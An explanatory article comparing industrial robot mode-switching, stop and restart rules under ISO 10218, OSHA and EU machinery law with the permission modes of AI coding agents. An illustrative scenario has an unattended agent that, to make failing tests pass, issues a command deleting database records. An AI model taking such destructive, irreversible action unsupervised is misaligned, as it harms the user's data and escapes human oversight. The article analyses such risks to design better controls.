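# Lessons from industrial robot mode-switching rules for the permission states of AI agents

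## Industrial robot modes and agent permission states

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that welds, paints, lifts or assembles things in a factory. In manual mode, a person standing nearby moves it slowly to teach it a task or correct one. In automatic mode, it runs its program without anyone commanding each motion, and people keep out of its reach. Switching between modes is dangerous because a robot that moves while somebody is working on it can kill them. Standards bodies and regulators have therefore written detailed rules about who may switch modes and under what conditions.

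Software agents now go through a similar change. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task on a computer by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Often a person approves each action at first, then gives the agent wider permissions and leaves it to continue unattended.

Industrial robots and AI agents are both common. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that a record 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic changed the default mode of its coding agent on four subscription plans. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a second AI model, called an action classifier, now by default approves or blocks actions that a person would otherwise have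 had to approve.

### The robot cell

The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) defines a series of terms, each building on the last. An industrial robot consists of the arm, the controller and whatever people use to program it. Adding a tool, such as a gripper or a welding gun, makes it a robot system. A robot application also includes the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that a robot cell is a robot application with safeguards that protect people.

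The layers matter because the danger depends on the whole arrangement. ISO gives the example that a small load, such as a hot metal bolt, can be harmful, while a large one, such as a box of paper tissues, can be harmless. For the same reason, the 2025 text does not use the term "collaborative robot". An application can be safe for people to share, but nobody can establish that by looking at the arm alone.

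The controller is the robot's computer together with its power supply. It reads the sensors, sends commands to the motors, and sometimes runs other machines in the cell. The teach pendant is a hand-held control connected to the controller. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the technical manual that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes for its inspectors, describes how a trained worker uses the pendant to lead the arm through a task, often while standing within its reach. The pendant usually includes an enabling device, a three-position switch that lets the arm move only while the worker holds it in the middle position. The arm stops if the worker lets go or squeezes harder, since a frightened person is likely to do one or the other.

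Several nested spaces surround the arm. The maximum space is everywhere the arm, its tool and its load can reach. Mechanical stops or software limits reduce this to the restricted space, and the operating space is the part the program actually uses. The safeguarded space is the area that guards or sensors protect from entry while the robot runs. The traditional safeguard is a fence with a gate, but light curtains, pressure mats and laser scanners also work. According to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, the newest US standard explicitly includes such sensors in its definition of safeguarded space.

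OSHA gives reasons to doubt that experienced workers could do without these precautions by learning how the robot moves. Programs are often complex, with some movements that happen only rarely, and one program can call another that runs at a different speed. Among human errors, OSHA names overfamiliarity as the most common problem, where people who know the application well put themselves in a hazardous position.

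### Modes, safety functions and stops

The OPC Foundation, drawing on ISO's vocabulary, defines an operating mode as a "state of the robot control system". In practice, the mode determines who controls the motion, how fast the robot may move and which safeguards apply. In manual reduced speed, the mode for teaching and adjusting, a person commands the arm from the pendant. The arm may move at no more than 250 mm per second, slow enough for a person to step away, and some of the cell's other safeguards may be inactive. In automatic mode, the program commands the arm at working speed, and every safeguard must be active. Manual reduced speed therefore protects people through slow motion and a hand on the switch, while automatic mode protects them by keeping them at a distance. The worst case is a mixture of the two, in which a person inside the fence is relying on slow motion while the robot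 runs in a mode that is safe only if the fence keeps people out.

A safety function is a part of the control system that protects people and is separate from the program that does the work. A program that moves the arm at 200 mm per second offers no protection, because its next line could raise the speed. If people rely on the speed for their safety, OSHA wants a safety function that monitors it. Designers must build and test these functions to stricter requirements than the rest of the controller. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, describes the draft standard in *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*. The draft includes an annex that sets out, for each function, the event that triggers it and the result it must produce. To check that nobody has tampered with the settings, OSHA suggests comparing their checksum, a short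 number computed from all of them, with the one from the last inspection.

A stop ends or suspends motion, and the robot standards distinguish several kinds. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), the companion standard for the robot itself, has separate clauses for the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop. A person in trouble triggers an emergency stop, typically with a red button. A safeguard triggers a protective stop, for instance when somebody opens a gate. A normal stop is the everyday way of bringing the machine to rest. A bystander can't tell from these terms whether the motors still have power. In a monitored standstill, power stays on while a safety function checks that the robot keeps still. OSHA explains that the robot may then resume without anyone pressing a button, provided that sensors have established that the space is empty. In other cases a person must first perform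 a reset, a deliberate act that clears the stop and permits a later start but does not itself cause motion. Lockout/tagout goes much further, since workers cut the machine off from its energy sources and put a lock on the cut-off.

### Which rules are law

ISO revised both parts of its international rules in February 2025. ISO 10218-1 is for robot manufacturers, and ISO 10218-2 is for integrators, the firms that turn a robot into a working cell. Both are written for workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. ISO 10218-2 also does not cover medical, military and household uses, among others.

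In September 2025 the US trade body, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), adopted the two parts as the American national standard ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The new edition replaces one from 2012 and is the first to use the term "monitored standstill" (A3, 2025). A third part, which has no ISO counterpart, followed in January 2026 for the companies that run robot cells. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* (2026) reports that American and Canadian experts wrote Part 3 because ISO standards do not cover what users must do. That gap mattered because the user's staff open the gate, clear the jam and turn the key.

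All of these documents are voluntary. OSHA's *Robotics* page says that the agency has no standard specific to the robotics industry, and it labels the ANSI and ISO texts "NOT OSHA regulations". American employers are instead bound by general rules that cover robots along with other machines. The most relevant here are 29 CFR 1910.147, on lockout/tagout, and 29 CFR 1910.212, on machine guarding. Even OSHA's robot chapter has no legal force of its own. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* notes that it "is not a rule". The chapter also still cites the 2012 edition of the American standard.

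Although these standards are voluntary, they carry some legal weight. In its chapter, OSHA directs inspectors to R15.06 when they evaluate a robot installation, and it advises employers to write compliance into their contracts with integrators, which makes the standard binding between those two parties. In the European Union the link with the law is closer. KAN explains that the ISO 10218 standards have had harmonised status there, so a manufacturer who follows them can presume conformity with the essential safety requirements of EU machinery law. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition of the European text, has an annex that matches the standard's clauses to those requirements. For example, it matches the clause on modes to the requirement on selecting control or operating modes, and the clause on restart interlocks to the requirement on starting. A manufacturer may still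 choose not to follow the standards, but must then show by other means that the machine meets the law.

### Agents, tool calls and permission states

The AI model inside an agent acts on a computer indirectly, by producing requests, known as tool calls, to run a command, change a file or send a message. An ordinary program, the host, receives each request and either carries it out, refuses it or asks a person. Permissions apply between the request and its execution.

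A permission state is the set of actions an agent may take at a given moment, including which of them need approval. Products bundle common states into named permission modes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the mode for reviewing every action is called Manual, according to Anthropic's documentation. A user at a terminal switches modes with a keyboard shortcut, and a status bar shows the active one.

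The mode is only part of an agent's permission state, however. According to Anthropic's documentation, the host first checks a tool call against deny rules, and a match blocks the call in any mode. The host then applies the mode. One mode approves file edits, for example, while bypassPermissions approves nearly every call that reaches this step. Next come allow rules, which the user or the organisation has written in advance. Any call still undecided goes to a final step that asks for a decision, typically from a person. Two sessions that display the same mode can therefore permit quite different things, because one user has accumulated allow rules that the other lacks. On a robot, by contrast, "manual reduced speed" sets the same limit of 250 mm per second for every user.

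In an ordinary case, a developer spends the afternoon using a coding agent to replace an outdated software library throughout a large project. She approves each command and adds rules that let the agent run a few harmless-looking ones without asking again. At seven in the evening, with the work half finished, she switches to a wider permission mode, tells the agent to continue until all the tests pass, and goes home. The time until she next looks at the screen is an unattended period, when the agent works and nobody is available to approve or stop its actions. At two in the morning, a test fails because of old records in a database, and the agent's next tool call is a command to delete them.

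ISO 8373 (ISO, 2021) defines an operator as the person designated to "start, monitor and stop the intended operation". The developer has started the agent, but in her absence no one is monitoring it or ready to stop it. A factory can leave a robot unwatched because a fence keeps people away from the arm. No such barrier surrounds the agent's working area, which includes the files the developer will need in the morning and any service that her passwords open.

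### Four questions for every transition

A change from one operating mode or permission state to another is a transition. Robots and agents have very different transitions, and so do different agents, but the same four questions apply to each of them:

1. Who or what may trigger the transition? It could be a person with a key, a sensor, a timer, a settings file or the machine itself.
2. What must be true first? A rule might demand an empty cell or a closed gate, or for an agent a fresh backup.
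3. Which permissions, power or pending work carry over into the new state?
4. What happens if the transition fails, or if nobody answers?

One accident in OSHA's chapter illustrates these questions. A service worker was cleaning the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning the reflector restored the sensor's signal, which caused the robot to resume its programmed path and strike the worker. The trigger was a sensor reading that the worker produced without meaning to start anything. No effective measure required the space to be empty before the robot moved. Power, automatic mode and the unfinished path had all carried over from before the pause. On the fourth question, the system did not prompt anyone before restarting, so a missing answer could not have kept the robot still. OSHA lists insufficient safeguarding and a failure to consider lockout/tagout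 among the possible causes.

The overnight agent's mode change worked differently. The developer deliberately switched modes with a keystroke. A default can also put a session into a more permissive mode before the user does anything, and Anthropic changed such a default in August 2026. In hindsight, before she switched, there should have been a recent copy of the database and no password in the session that could reach live data. The afternoon's allow rules, any process the agent had left running, and the developer's own access rights all carried over into the night.

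The answer to the fourth question depends on the mode she chose. If the host waits for a person, the request to delete the records stays on the screen until morning and the work stops. In dontAsk mode, Anthropic explains, the host denies any call that would need approval, because that mode never prompts. In bypassPermissions mode, the host runs the command and the records are gone by the time she wakes up, unless a deny rule or one of the mode's few exceptions applies.

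## Choosing between manual and automatic mode under ISO 10218

Clause 5.2.7 of ISO 10218-1 covers the switch that selects an industrial robot's mode, and the modes themselves. Other clauses cover how the robot shows its status (5.2.5), which control station may start it (5.5.1), how the controller monitors its speed (5.5.3) and how the enabling device works (5.5.4). All of these clauses help to prevent the worst case already described, in which a person inside the fence relies on the robot moving slowly while it is in automatic mode.

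### The mode selector

According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary of the new edition, the mode selector is a switch that can be locked in each position, such as a key switch whose key can be inserted and removed at every setting. Each position must be clearly identifiable and allow only one mode.

The lock matters because whoever changes the mode usually walks away from the switch. A technician who turns the key to manual and takes it away prevents a colleague who finds the robot idle from switching it back to automatic. This works only if the key can be removed in the manual position too. The rule of one mode per position excludes any setting whose meaning depends on something out of sight, such as a software option.

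*Operational Mode*, a page in Universal Robots' manual, requires an external mode selector to be outside the safeguarded space. This keeps the person selecting automatic mode out of that space, but other people may still be inside.

ANSI notes that a manufacturer may use access codes or another means of restricting certain functions instead of a key switch for the selector. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, a guide from the German accident insurers that follows the older edition of the standard, accepts codes only if they are as safe as a lockable switch, and asks designers to consider how people might defeat them. That level of safety is hard to match because several people can know the same code, and one of them can enter it while a technician is still beside the arm. A technician can prevent this with a key switch by carrying the only key into the cell. However, a key works for anyone who picks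 it up, while each worker can have a different code, which lets the controller distinguish a trained programmer from a passer-by.

The selector also has to work when part of the controller fails. DGUV counts it among the safety-related parts of the control system, along with the emergency stop and the enabling device, and a single fault in such a part must not remove the protection. In *Operating mode*, a manual page from the German drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, a selector connected to the robot's safety controller sets the mode. The process controller, which runs the production task, may set the mode only if the machine has no safety controller. Universal Robots lets users change modes on the teach pendant or through a software interface called the Dashboard Server, but if an integrator has fitted an external selector, it overrides both.

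The standard includes a clause on status indication because a locked selector is of little use to someone who can't tell which mode it is set to. The Slovak edition from ÚNMS SR links that clause to the European requirements on information devices, warning devices and ergonomics. Other machines and programs may also need to read the mode. OPC Foundation's *OperationalModeEnumeration*, part of a common format for sending a robot's state to other software, has a value for each mode and another, "other", for times when no mode is valid. Its examples are a system that is still booting, an uncalibrated robot and a failure in the safety system. Without that value, a screen might keep showing "manual reduced speed" when the controller could no longer guarantee the speed.

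### The three modes

The standard has three modes: manual reduced speed, manual high speed and automatic. Many people in the trade call the first two T1 and T2. Some pendants instead use the labels Teach, Play and Remote, which can mislead. Teach is manual and Play is automatic. Remote is probably closest to what the OPC Foundation lists as "automatic external", in which the robot runs automatically on commands from another controller.

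The table follows DGUV, and so the older edition. Hold-to-run means that the arm moves only while a person keeps a control pressed.

| | Manual reduced speed (T1) | Manual high speed (T2) | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Setting up and programming | Testing a program at working speed | Production |
| Speed | At most 250 mm/s | Up to full working speed | Full working speed |
| Controls that must stay pressed | Enabling device and hold-to-run | Enabling device and hold-to-run | None |
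| Gates and other safeguards | May be open or inactive | May be open or inactive | Must be closed and working |
| Further condition | Selector in its own position | Protected place for the person, at least 0.5 m between fence and robot | Selector in its own position |

In automatic mode, people normally stay outside the robot's safeguarded space. They can share it with the robot if the integrator has designed the application for that, with safety functions that slow or stop the robot as someone approaches or limit the force of any contact. According to OSHA, such applications do their collaborative work in automatic mode.

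Manual high-speed mode (T2) keeps the gate open without the low speed that makes an open gate acceptable. Technicians want it because a program that works well at 250 mm/s may not at working speed, for instance if a heavy load starts to swing. ABB's *Robot operating modes* (2020) describes the mode as optional, and DGUV wants reduced speed wherever the state of the art allows it. If several robots in one cell run in T2 at once, their reaches may overlap, and each operator then needs a safe place to stand.

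High speed is also temporary. Under DGUV's rules, the technician has to select it with an additional button press, and has to select it again if the enabling device goes unused for more than five minutes. Universal Robots resets its speed limit after the same interval. A technician who returns from a longer break will therefore find the robot slow again, even if she selected high speed before leaving. DGUV adds that this timer is not a safety function, so nobody should rely on it for protection.

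### Three positions of the enabling device

The enabling device is meant to stop the robot when the person holding it loses control of the situation. It has a three-position switch, and the robot can move only while the switch is held in the middle position. Releasing the switch returns it to the first position, and squeezing it hard pushes it past a pressure point into the third, which DGUV calls the panic position.

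Older enabling switches have only two positions and stop the robot when the operator lets go, so they protect someone who falls, faints, jumps back or drops the pendant. They fail when the operator's hand clenches. Someone the arm has pinned against a post may grip the switch as hard as they can, and a two-position switch then allows the robot to keep moving. On a three-position switch, squeezing that hard reaches the third position, which stops the robot.

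As a clenched hand relaxes, the switch passes from the third position back through the second. If it permitted motion there, the arm could move again just as the person was recovering. DGUV therefore requires that this return produce no enabling signal, so the person has to let go and press again.

Only three-position enabling switches are allowed on robots built since February 2007. No European rule requires replacing two-position switches on older machines, and DGUV concedes that they are more comfortable to hold for a long time because the hand doesn't have to find and keep a pressure point. DGUV still prefers three-position switches in very confined spaces.

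Pressing the enabling device should never start a movement by itself. It only permits movement, and a second control, usually a hold-to-run key on the pendant, commands it. DGUV notes that the hold-to-run key doesn't have to meet the strict reliability requirements that apply to the enabling device, so a faulty key can leave its command permanently on. The arm then moves as soon as somebody presses the enabling device. DGUV wants employers to mention this in training.

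Working without an enabling device is worse. OSHA describes a robot that moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker, and it lists a teach pendant with no enabling device among the possible causes.

The enabling device does nothing in automatic mode, as Universal Robots states. This is the practical reason for the care over the mode selector and its display. A technician who wrongly thinks the robot is in manual mode may hold the enabling device correctly and release it at the right moment, but the arm will keep moving. The pendant's emergency stop button would still work, but she would have to think of it and find it.

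### What the 250 mm/s limit does

The limit gives people time. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone needs half a second to notice a wrong movement and react. The arm's travel in that time is its speed multiplied by the reaction time:

- at 250 mm/s, 250 × 0.5 = 125 mm, a little more than the width of a hand;
- at 2,000 mm/s, a plausible working speed, 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 mm.

Braking adds to both distances. If the arm slows evenly to a stop over another 0.2 seconds, also an invented figure, it travels another 25 mm in the first case and 200 mm in the second. The faster arm would also hit much harder, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an arm moving eight times as fast has 64 times the energy.

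The same arithmetic explains the half-metre gap in manual high speed. At 250 mm/s the arm would take two seconds to cross 500 mm, which is long enough for a person to step aside. At 2,000 mm/s it would take a quarter of a second, which is less than the assumed reaction time, so the gap protects people only if something keeps the arm out of it. DGUV accordingly gives a restricted range of motion as the example of how to create the protected place.

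A speed of 250 mm/s is not always slow enough. DGUV generally expects only a risk of bumping into people at that speed, but the arm should move more slowly where it could crush or shear, such as when it positions a part against a fixture. A hand between a gripper and a steel table has much less than 125 mm of clearance, the distance the arm travels in half a second at 250 mm/s.

The effect of the 250 mm/s limit also depends on where the speed is measured. DGUV measures it at the tool holder, the end of the arm where the tool attaches, but the tip of a long tool can move considerably faster. If the wrist turns in place at one radian per second (about 57 degrees per second), the tool holder stays where it is while the tip of a 400 mm tool moves at 400 mm/s. OSHA asks for 250 mm/s or less on any part of the application during teaching, and Universal Robots has default limits for both the tool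 and the elbow.

In some arm positions, a speed limit that applies only at the tool does not keep the rest of the arm slow. The Association for Advancing Automation's *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy* describes singularities, positions from which the arm has an unlimited number of correct ways to reach the next point. When the controller picks one, the joints may swing faster than the slow-speed limit even though the tip of the tool stands still. The elbow can then endanger someone teaching the robot who leans in to watch the tip.

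### One control station in charge

The Association for Advancing Automation calls the pendant, as the "single point of control", the primary safeguard for a person teaching a robot. A robot can accept commands from several places, including a panel outside the fence, the computer that runs the production line and the pendant. Single point of control means that while one of these is controlling the robot, the others cannot start it. Without this rule, the pendant would protect the teacher from her own mistakes but not from someone else starting the robot.

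Robot makers have long had versions of this. In an older ABB manual, in ManualsLib's *Emergency stops*, programs at reduced speed can start only from the pendant, with the enabling device active. An older Denso manual, in ManualsLib's *"Single point of control" function*, also applies the idea to automatic running. In one of the Denso robot's limited modes, a program can start from the pendant but not from an external device, and the pendant can't switch the robot to external control.

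A teacher who has control of the robot doesn't automatically have control of the equipment around it. A conveyor or a clamp can injure her too, and OSHA says that she must have control of both the robot and the associated equipment. If the integrator has connected the enabling device to those machines, releasing it stops them along with the arm.

One person's enabling device does little to protect a second person. DGUV assumes that only the programmer is in the danger zone and treats the manual-mode measures as protection for the programmer. Anyone else who has to be inside needs additional protection, such as their own enabling device. A colleague on the far side of the arm may be the only one who can see that it is about to trap him, so he needs to be able to stop it himself.

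### A teaching job from start to finish

A welding robot has started placing a seam a few millimetres to one side. The sequence below combines the rules above with instructions from the manufacturers' manuals.

1. The robot is running in automatic mode behind a closed gate. The technician brings it to a normal stop. She needs the arm to move under power, so she can't lock out its energy as she would for most repairs. OSHA says that a robot should be in manual mode when people must work inside with the power on.
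2. At the selector, outside the fence, she turns the key to manual reduced speed, checks that the display agrees, and takes the key with her.
3. She opens the gate. In automatic mode this would have triggered a protective stop, but in the older ABB manual that particular stop is inactive at reduced speed. The fence no longer protects her. Slow motion and the switch in her hand now do.
4. On a robot from Universal Robots, she must fully release the enabling device and press it again after the change of mode before the arm will move. A grip that began in automatic mode doesn't count as permission in manual.
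5. Holding the device in its middle position, she steers the arm to the seam with the pendant's keys, corrects the stored point, and runs the program slowly to check it. Universal Robots would prefer her to do this from outside the safeguarded space wherever possible.
6. She saves the program, which automatic mode would not let her do, and leaves with the pendant. She makes sure that nobody else is inside, closes the gate, and restores every safeguard that she had suspended.
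7. Only now does she turn the key to automatic. The program still needs a separate start command.

The order of the last two steps matters. Universal Robots requires that all suspended safeguards work again before anyone selects automatic mode. If the technician turned the key before closing the gate, the robot would be in a mode that relies on the fence while the fence was open. The selector can't detect whether the cell is empty, so the technician has to check, and in a large cell with blind corners her check is the least dependable part of the procedure.

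### The European rule on running with a guard disabled

European machinery law covers most of this in a few sentences that apply to machines of every kind. They are in essential requirement 1.2.5, on the selection of control or operating modes, in Annex I of the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006). *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which repeals the directive, keeps the requirement under the same number in Annex III. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two specialists at a maker of robot controls, gives 20 January 2027 as the date the regulation takes over.

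The chosen mode must override every other mode except the emergency stop. If the modes call for different protective measures or working procedures, the machine needs a selector that can be locked in each position, with one clearly identifiable mode per position. A manufacturer may instead use another method that limits certain functions to certain categories of operator. ISO's rule on the selector closely follows these requirements.

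A further part deals with machines that sometimes have to run with a guard open or removed, or with a protective device disabled. In the directive's vocabulary a guard is a physical barrier, such as a fence, and a protective device is anything else that reduces the risk, such as a light curtain. In that situation the selector must do four things at once:

1. disable all other modes;
2. allow hazardous functions only through controls that a person has to keep actuating;
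3. allow those functions only under conditions of reduced risk, and prevent hazards from linked sequences;
4. prevent anyone from setting off a hazardous function by acting on the machine's sensors, whether on purpose or by accident.

Manual reduced speed fits these conditions well. The locked selector meets the first, the enabling device and hold-to-run key meet the second, and the 250 mm/s limit provides the reduced risk in the third. "Linked sequences" are series of steps in which each step triggers the next, as when a part arriving on a conveyor starts the robot's cycle.

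In the accident with the light-beam reflector, a mode that met the fourth condition would have kept the arm still until somebody pressed and held a control, even after cleaning the reflector restored the sensor's signal.

If a task can't meet all four conditions at once, the selector must activate other protective measures that make the intervention area safe. Manual high speed is arguably such a case, since full working speed is hard to describe as a reduced risk, and the protected place half a metre from the fence looks like a substitute measure. The operator must also be able to control the parts being worked on from the place where the adjustment happens, which on a robot is done with the teach pendant.

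According to the ÚNMS SR edition, following clause 5.2.7 gives a presumption of conformity only while the EU cites the standard in its *Official Journal*.

### What changed from the 2011 edition

The foreword to ISO 10218-1 lists "mode requirements" among the main changes but doesn't describe what changed. The basic scheme is the same. The 2011 edition had the same three modes under the same names, and DGUV, working from the older text, already described access codes as an alternative to a lockable selector.

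The clearest change is in how speed is monitored. Under the older edition, according to DGUV, a manufacturer could rely on the enabling device alone, without safe monitoring of the 250 mm/s limit, if the risk assessment supported it. The arm's ordinary control program would then limit the speed, with no independent check. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes, with a force test for the smaller, weaker machines of Class I. KEBA reported a year before publication that Class II robots, which include ordinary factory arms, would need safely monitored speed in manual reduced speed mode. ISO 10218-2, the companion standard for complete cells, also makes the reduced-speed function mandatory, with a limit no higher than 250 mm/s, according to a table from IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm.

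The reliability requirement for such a function has also changed. The old rule required redundant channels, so that one could fail without the other. According to KEBA, the new text adds other ways to comply, one of which caps the probability of a dangerous failure at 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 258 years of continuous running. With a low enough failure rate, a manufacturer might no longer need redundant channels, and KEBA's specialists wondered whether single-channel safety systems would follow. Whether that would be progress is debatable, because a calculated failure rate leaves out faults that nobody foresaw, which a second channel guards against.

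The published edition of ISO 10218-1 also moves single-point-of-control from the general rules for controls, where the 2021 draft placed it, to the safety functions. This suggests that ISO now expects manufacturers to build and test it to the stricter standard for such functions. The change fits the general direction of the revision, which makes implied safety requirements explicit, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). New cybersecurity requirements also apply wherever an attack could affect safety, so they are relevant to mode selection on any robot that accepts mode changes over a network.

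The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 doesn't apply to robots built before its publication, and European standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards. A technician may therefore work on the same day in one cell where an independent function monitors the arm's speed and in another where only the switch in her hand can stop an arm that moves too fast.

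## Restarting a stopped robot

A robot arm that stands still may have no power or may be seconds away from moving, and the two can look the same from the gate. Anyone about to go in needs to know what stopped the arm and what could start it again. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. It counts two symbols for a robot's states in the 2011 edition, both for operating modes, and seven in the 2025 edition. The additions include power off and emergency stop.

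### Stops and stop categories

The European machinery directive requires the emergency stop to back up other safeguards, not replace them. Once pressed, the button must stay engaged, and releasing it must allow a restart without starting the machine.

A protective stop may happen many times in a shift, for instance whenever an operator opens the gate to take out a finished part. The 2011 edition allowed for this by letting a protective stop reset manually or automatically, while an emergency stop always needed a manual reset.

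The normal stop should bring the robot to rest safely, for example without dropping its load. IBF Solutions adds that having a normal stop should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. An operator who presses the emergency stop at every break may leave the arm halfway through a weld, and colleagues may stop treating its use as a sign that somebody needs help.

To describe what happens to the power, engineers use the stop categories of IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines.

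| Category | How the arm comes to rest | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the brakes stop the arm | Off |
| 1 | The controller slows the arm to a stop, then the power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The controller slows the arm to a stop | On |

A category 0 stop depends least on the electronics, since it works even if the controller has crashed. But nothing steers the arm while the brakes slow it, so it can leave its programmed path and hit a fixture. In a category 1 stop, the controller keeps steering the arm until it is at rest. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A category 2 stop is the quickest to recover from, but the arm stays powered, so a person beside it relies on the electronics to keep it still.

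The directive generally requires a machine to cut the energy supply to its motors once it has stopped. It allows an exception, the "operational stop", when production needs the power to stay on, but the stop must then be monitored and maintained. The table of legal correspondences in the Slovak edition from ÚNMS SR links this exception to the clause on protective stops. A stopped robot can therefore stay powered behind an open gate and comply with the law if a safety function monitors the stop.

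### The restart interlock

A restart interlock keeps a stopped robot still until a person has taken certain steps. A start interlock does the same when somebody first switches the machine on. Clause 5.5.2 of ISO 10218-1 covers both interlocks and the reset, and Annex I adds a diagram of how to implement them. The annex is informative, so manufacturers may implement them differently. Clause 5.2.9 covers the means of initiating automatic operation. Both clauses serve the directive's requirement that a machine normally start only when somebody deliberately uses a control provided for that purpose, including after a stoppage, whatever the cause.

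Suppose that a robot in automatic mode has dropped a part, and the operator goes in to pick it up.

1. She opens the gate, which triggers a protective stop. The control system stores the fact that a stop has occurred, so the robot's stillness no longer depends on the position of the gate.
2. She picks up the part, walks out and closes the gate. The condition that caused the stop has cleared, but the robot stays still.
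3. From a place outside with a view of the whole safeguarded space, she checks that nobody is there and presses the reset button.
4. If every safeguard is working, the control system accepts the reset and releases the interlock. The robot still does not move.
5. She gives a start command with a separate control, and the program continues.

Hartmann and colleagues list clause 5.5.2 among the items that the 2011 edition of Part 1 lacked entirely. The practice is older. An engineer on the forum PLCtalk quoted a clause titled *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, which appears to come from an earlier version of ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems. The clause calls for a separate, manually operated device that works only when all safety functions and safeguards are operative.

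The same clause makes the reset take effect when the operator releases the button, so a jammed or taped-down button can't produce a reset. If pressing were enough, a stuck button could reset every stop as soon as its cause cleared, disabling the interlock without anybody noticing.

The reset also must not weaken the safety function it belongs to. A gate switch's two redundant channels add little protection if a single broken wire can produce a false reset signal. For safety functions in general, Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires performance level d on Class II robots and level b on the weaker Class I. In ISO 13849-1, level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level b means fewer than one per 100,000 hours.

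A separate start command matters more in a cell with several gates than in one where the same person presses reset and then start within a second or two. A reset button beside each gate lets somebody there confirm that their part of the cell is empty, while the robot waits for one start command from the main panel. If resetting also started the robot, the last person to press a button would set it moving without having seen the rest of the cell.

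Step 3 is the weakest point, because the button works whether or not the person pressing it has looked carefully. Omron's *Let's Get Practical*, a guide to an earlier version of the rules, describes a visual check as suitable for smaller systems with limited access to the hazardous area. It quotes the requirement that start and reset controls should have "a clear and unobstructed view of the safeguarded space".

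When the operator can't see the whole area from outside, the clause on PLCtalk requires a special reset procedure. A common one uses a second button at the blind spot. The operator presses it on her way out, then has a limited time to close the gate and press the outer button. This forces her to walk past the blind spot, although somebody could still slip in behind her. As a last resort, Microsoft's *5.1 Robot Safety Basics*, part of the company's own safety rules, requires the safeguard to be easy to unlock from the inside, with or without power, wherever a person's whole body can get in.

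### Closed gates and returning power

ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk, describes an unexpected start-up as one that puts people at risk because they did not expect it. It lists causes such as a fault in the control system, a start button or sensor being triggered at the wrong time, gravity, and the return of power after an interruption. Clause 5.2.2 of ISO 10218-1 requires protection from such start-ups.

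A closed gate is poor evidence that a cell is empty, because the gate may have swung shut behind a technician, or a colleague may have pushed it closed in passing. If closing it started the robot, someone could cause an accident without meaning to start anything. Microsoft therefore requires that putting a safeguard back not restart operation automatically. In automatic mode, the gate must be closed before the robot can restart, but closing it is not enough to restart the robot.

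During a power cut, a robot looks switched off, and a worker may reach in to free a part. Power can return without anyone in the building restoring it, and if the arm then resumes its program, it could injure the worker.

The traditional protection is a relay that holds itself on. Pressing the start button energises the relay's coil, and one of the relay's own contacts then keeps the coil supplied after the operator lets go. A power cut opens that contact, so when the supply returns, the coil stays off until somebody presses start again. Designers of computer-based controllers have to build in this protection deliberately, because software can save "running" as a state and restore it at boot. The controller may save the program's place in the task, as long as it discards the old start command.

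ÚNMS SR's table links the legal requirement on power failure to the clauses on interlocks, holding the arm's position, and power loss. These clauses are needed because losing power can cause movement. OSHA warns that an arm can drop on a worker when a hydraulic line loses pressure. On electric robots, the usual remedy is a brake that springs apply and electricity releases, so a power cut locks the joints.

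### Monitored standstill

Cutting the power at every stop wastes time if a robot pauses once a minute. Monitored standstill avoids this by keeping the power on after a category 2 stop. Under the 2011 edition, any unintended movement in this state had to trigger a category 0 stop, which immediately cuts power to the motors.

Hartmann and colleagues include monitored standstill among the functions missing from the 2011 edition, but their own table shows that this edition had a "safety-rated monitored stop". ANSI describes the new term as a replacement for the old one, so the main changes were the name and the function's place in the standard. The new name is arguably better, because "stop" suggests a single event, while a person beside the arm depends on it staying still.

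A typical use is a station where an operator loads parts by hand. The robot stops before she steps in, stays still while she works and resumes after she leaves. Robotics Center's *Safety-Rated Monitored Stop* calls this the simplest collaborative mode to implement. The mode does not replace lockout/tagout during repairs, because the energy that could move the arm is still connected.

### Resuming without a button press

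The directive allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without human intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. When people can approach the robot, a safe restart depends on sensors detecting that everyone is out of danger, which is harder than detecting that someone has entered.

A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening that detects a person only while she interrupts them. Once she has stepped through, the beams are clear again, so a robot that resumed whenever the curtain was clear would start with her standing next to it. The curtain therefore needs a manual reset, unless it is so close to the hazard that nobody fits behind it or another sensor, such as a floor-level laser scanner, covers the area beyond. A scanner fault must also keep the robot stopped, just as a detected person would, or a broken scanner would make an occupied cell appear empty.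 In the reflector accident, the robot resumed because a beam was clear, although the worker was still within reach.

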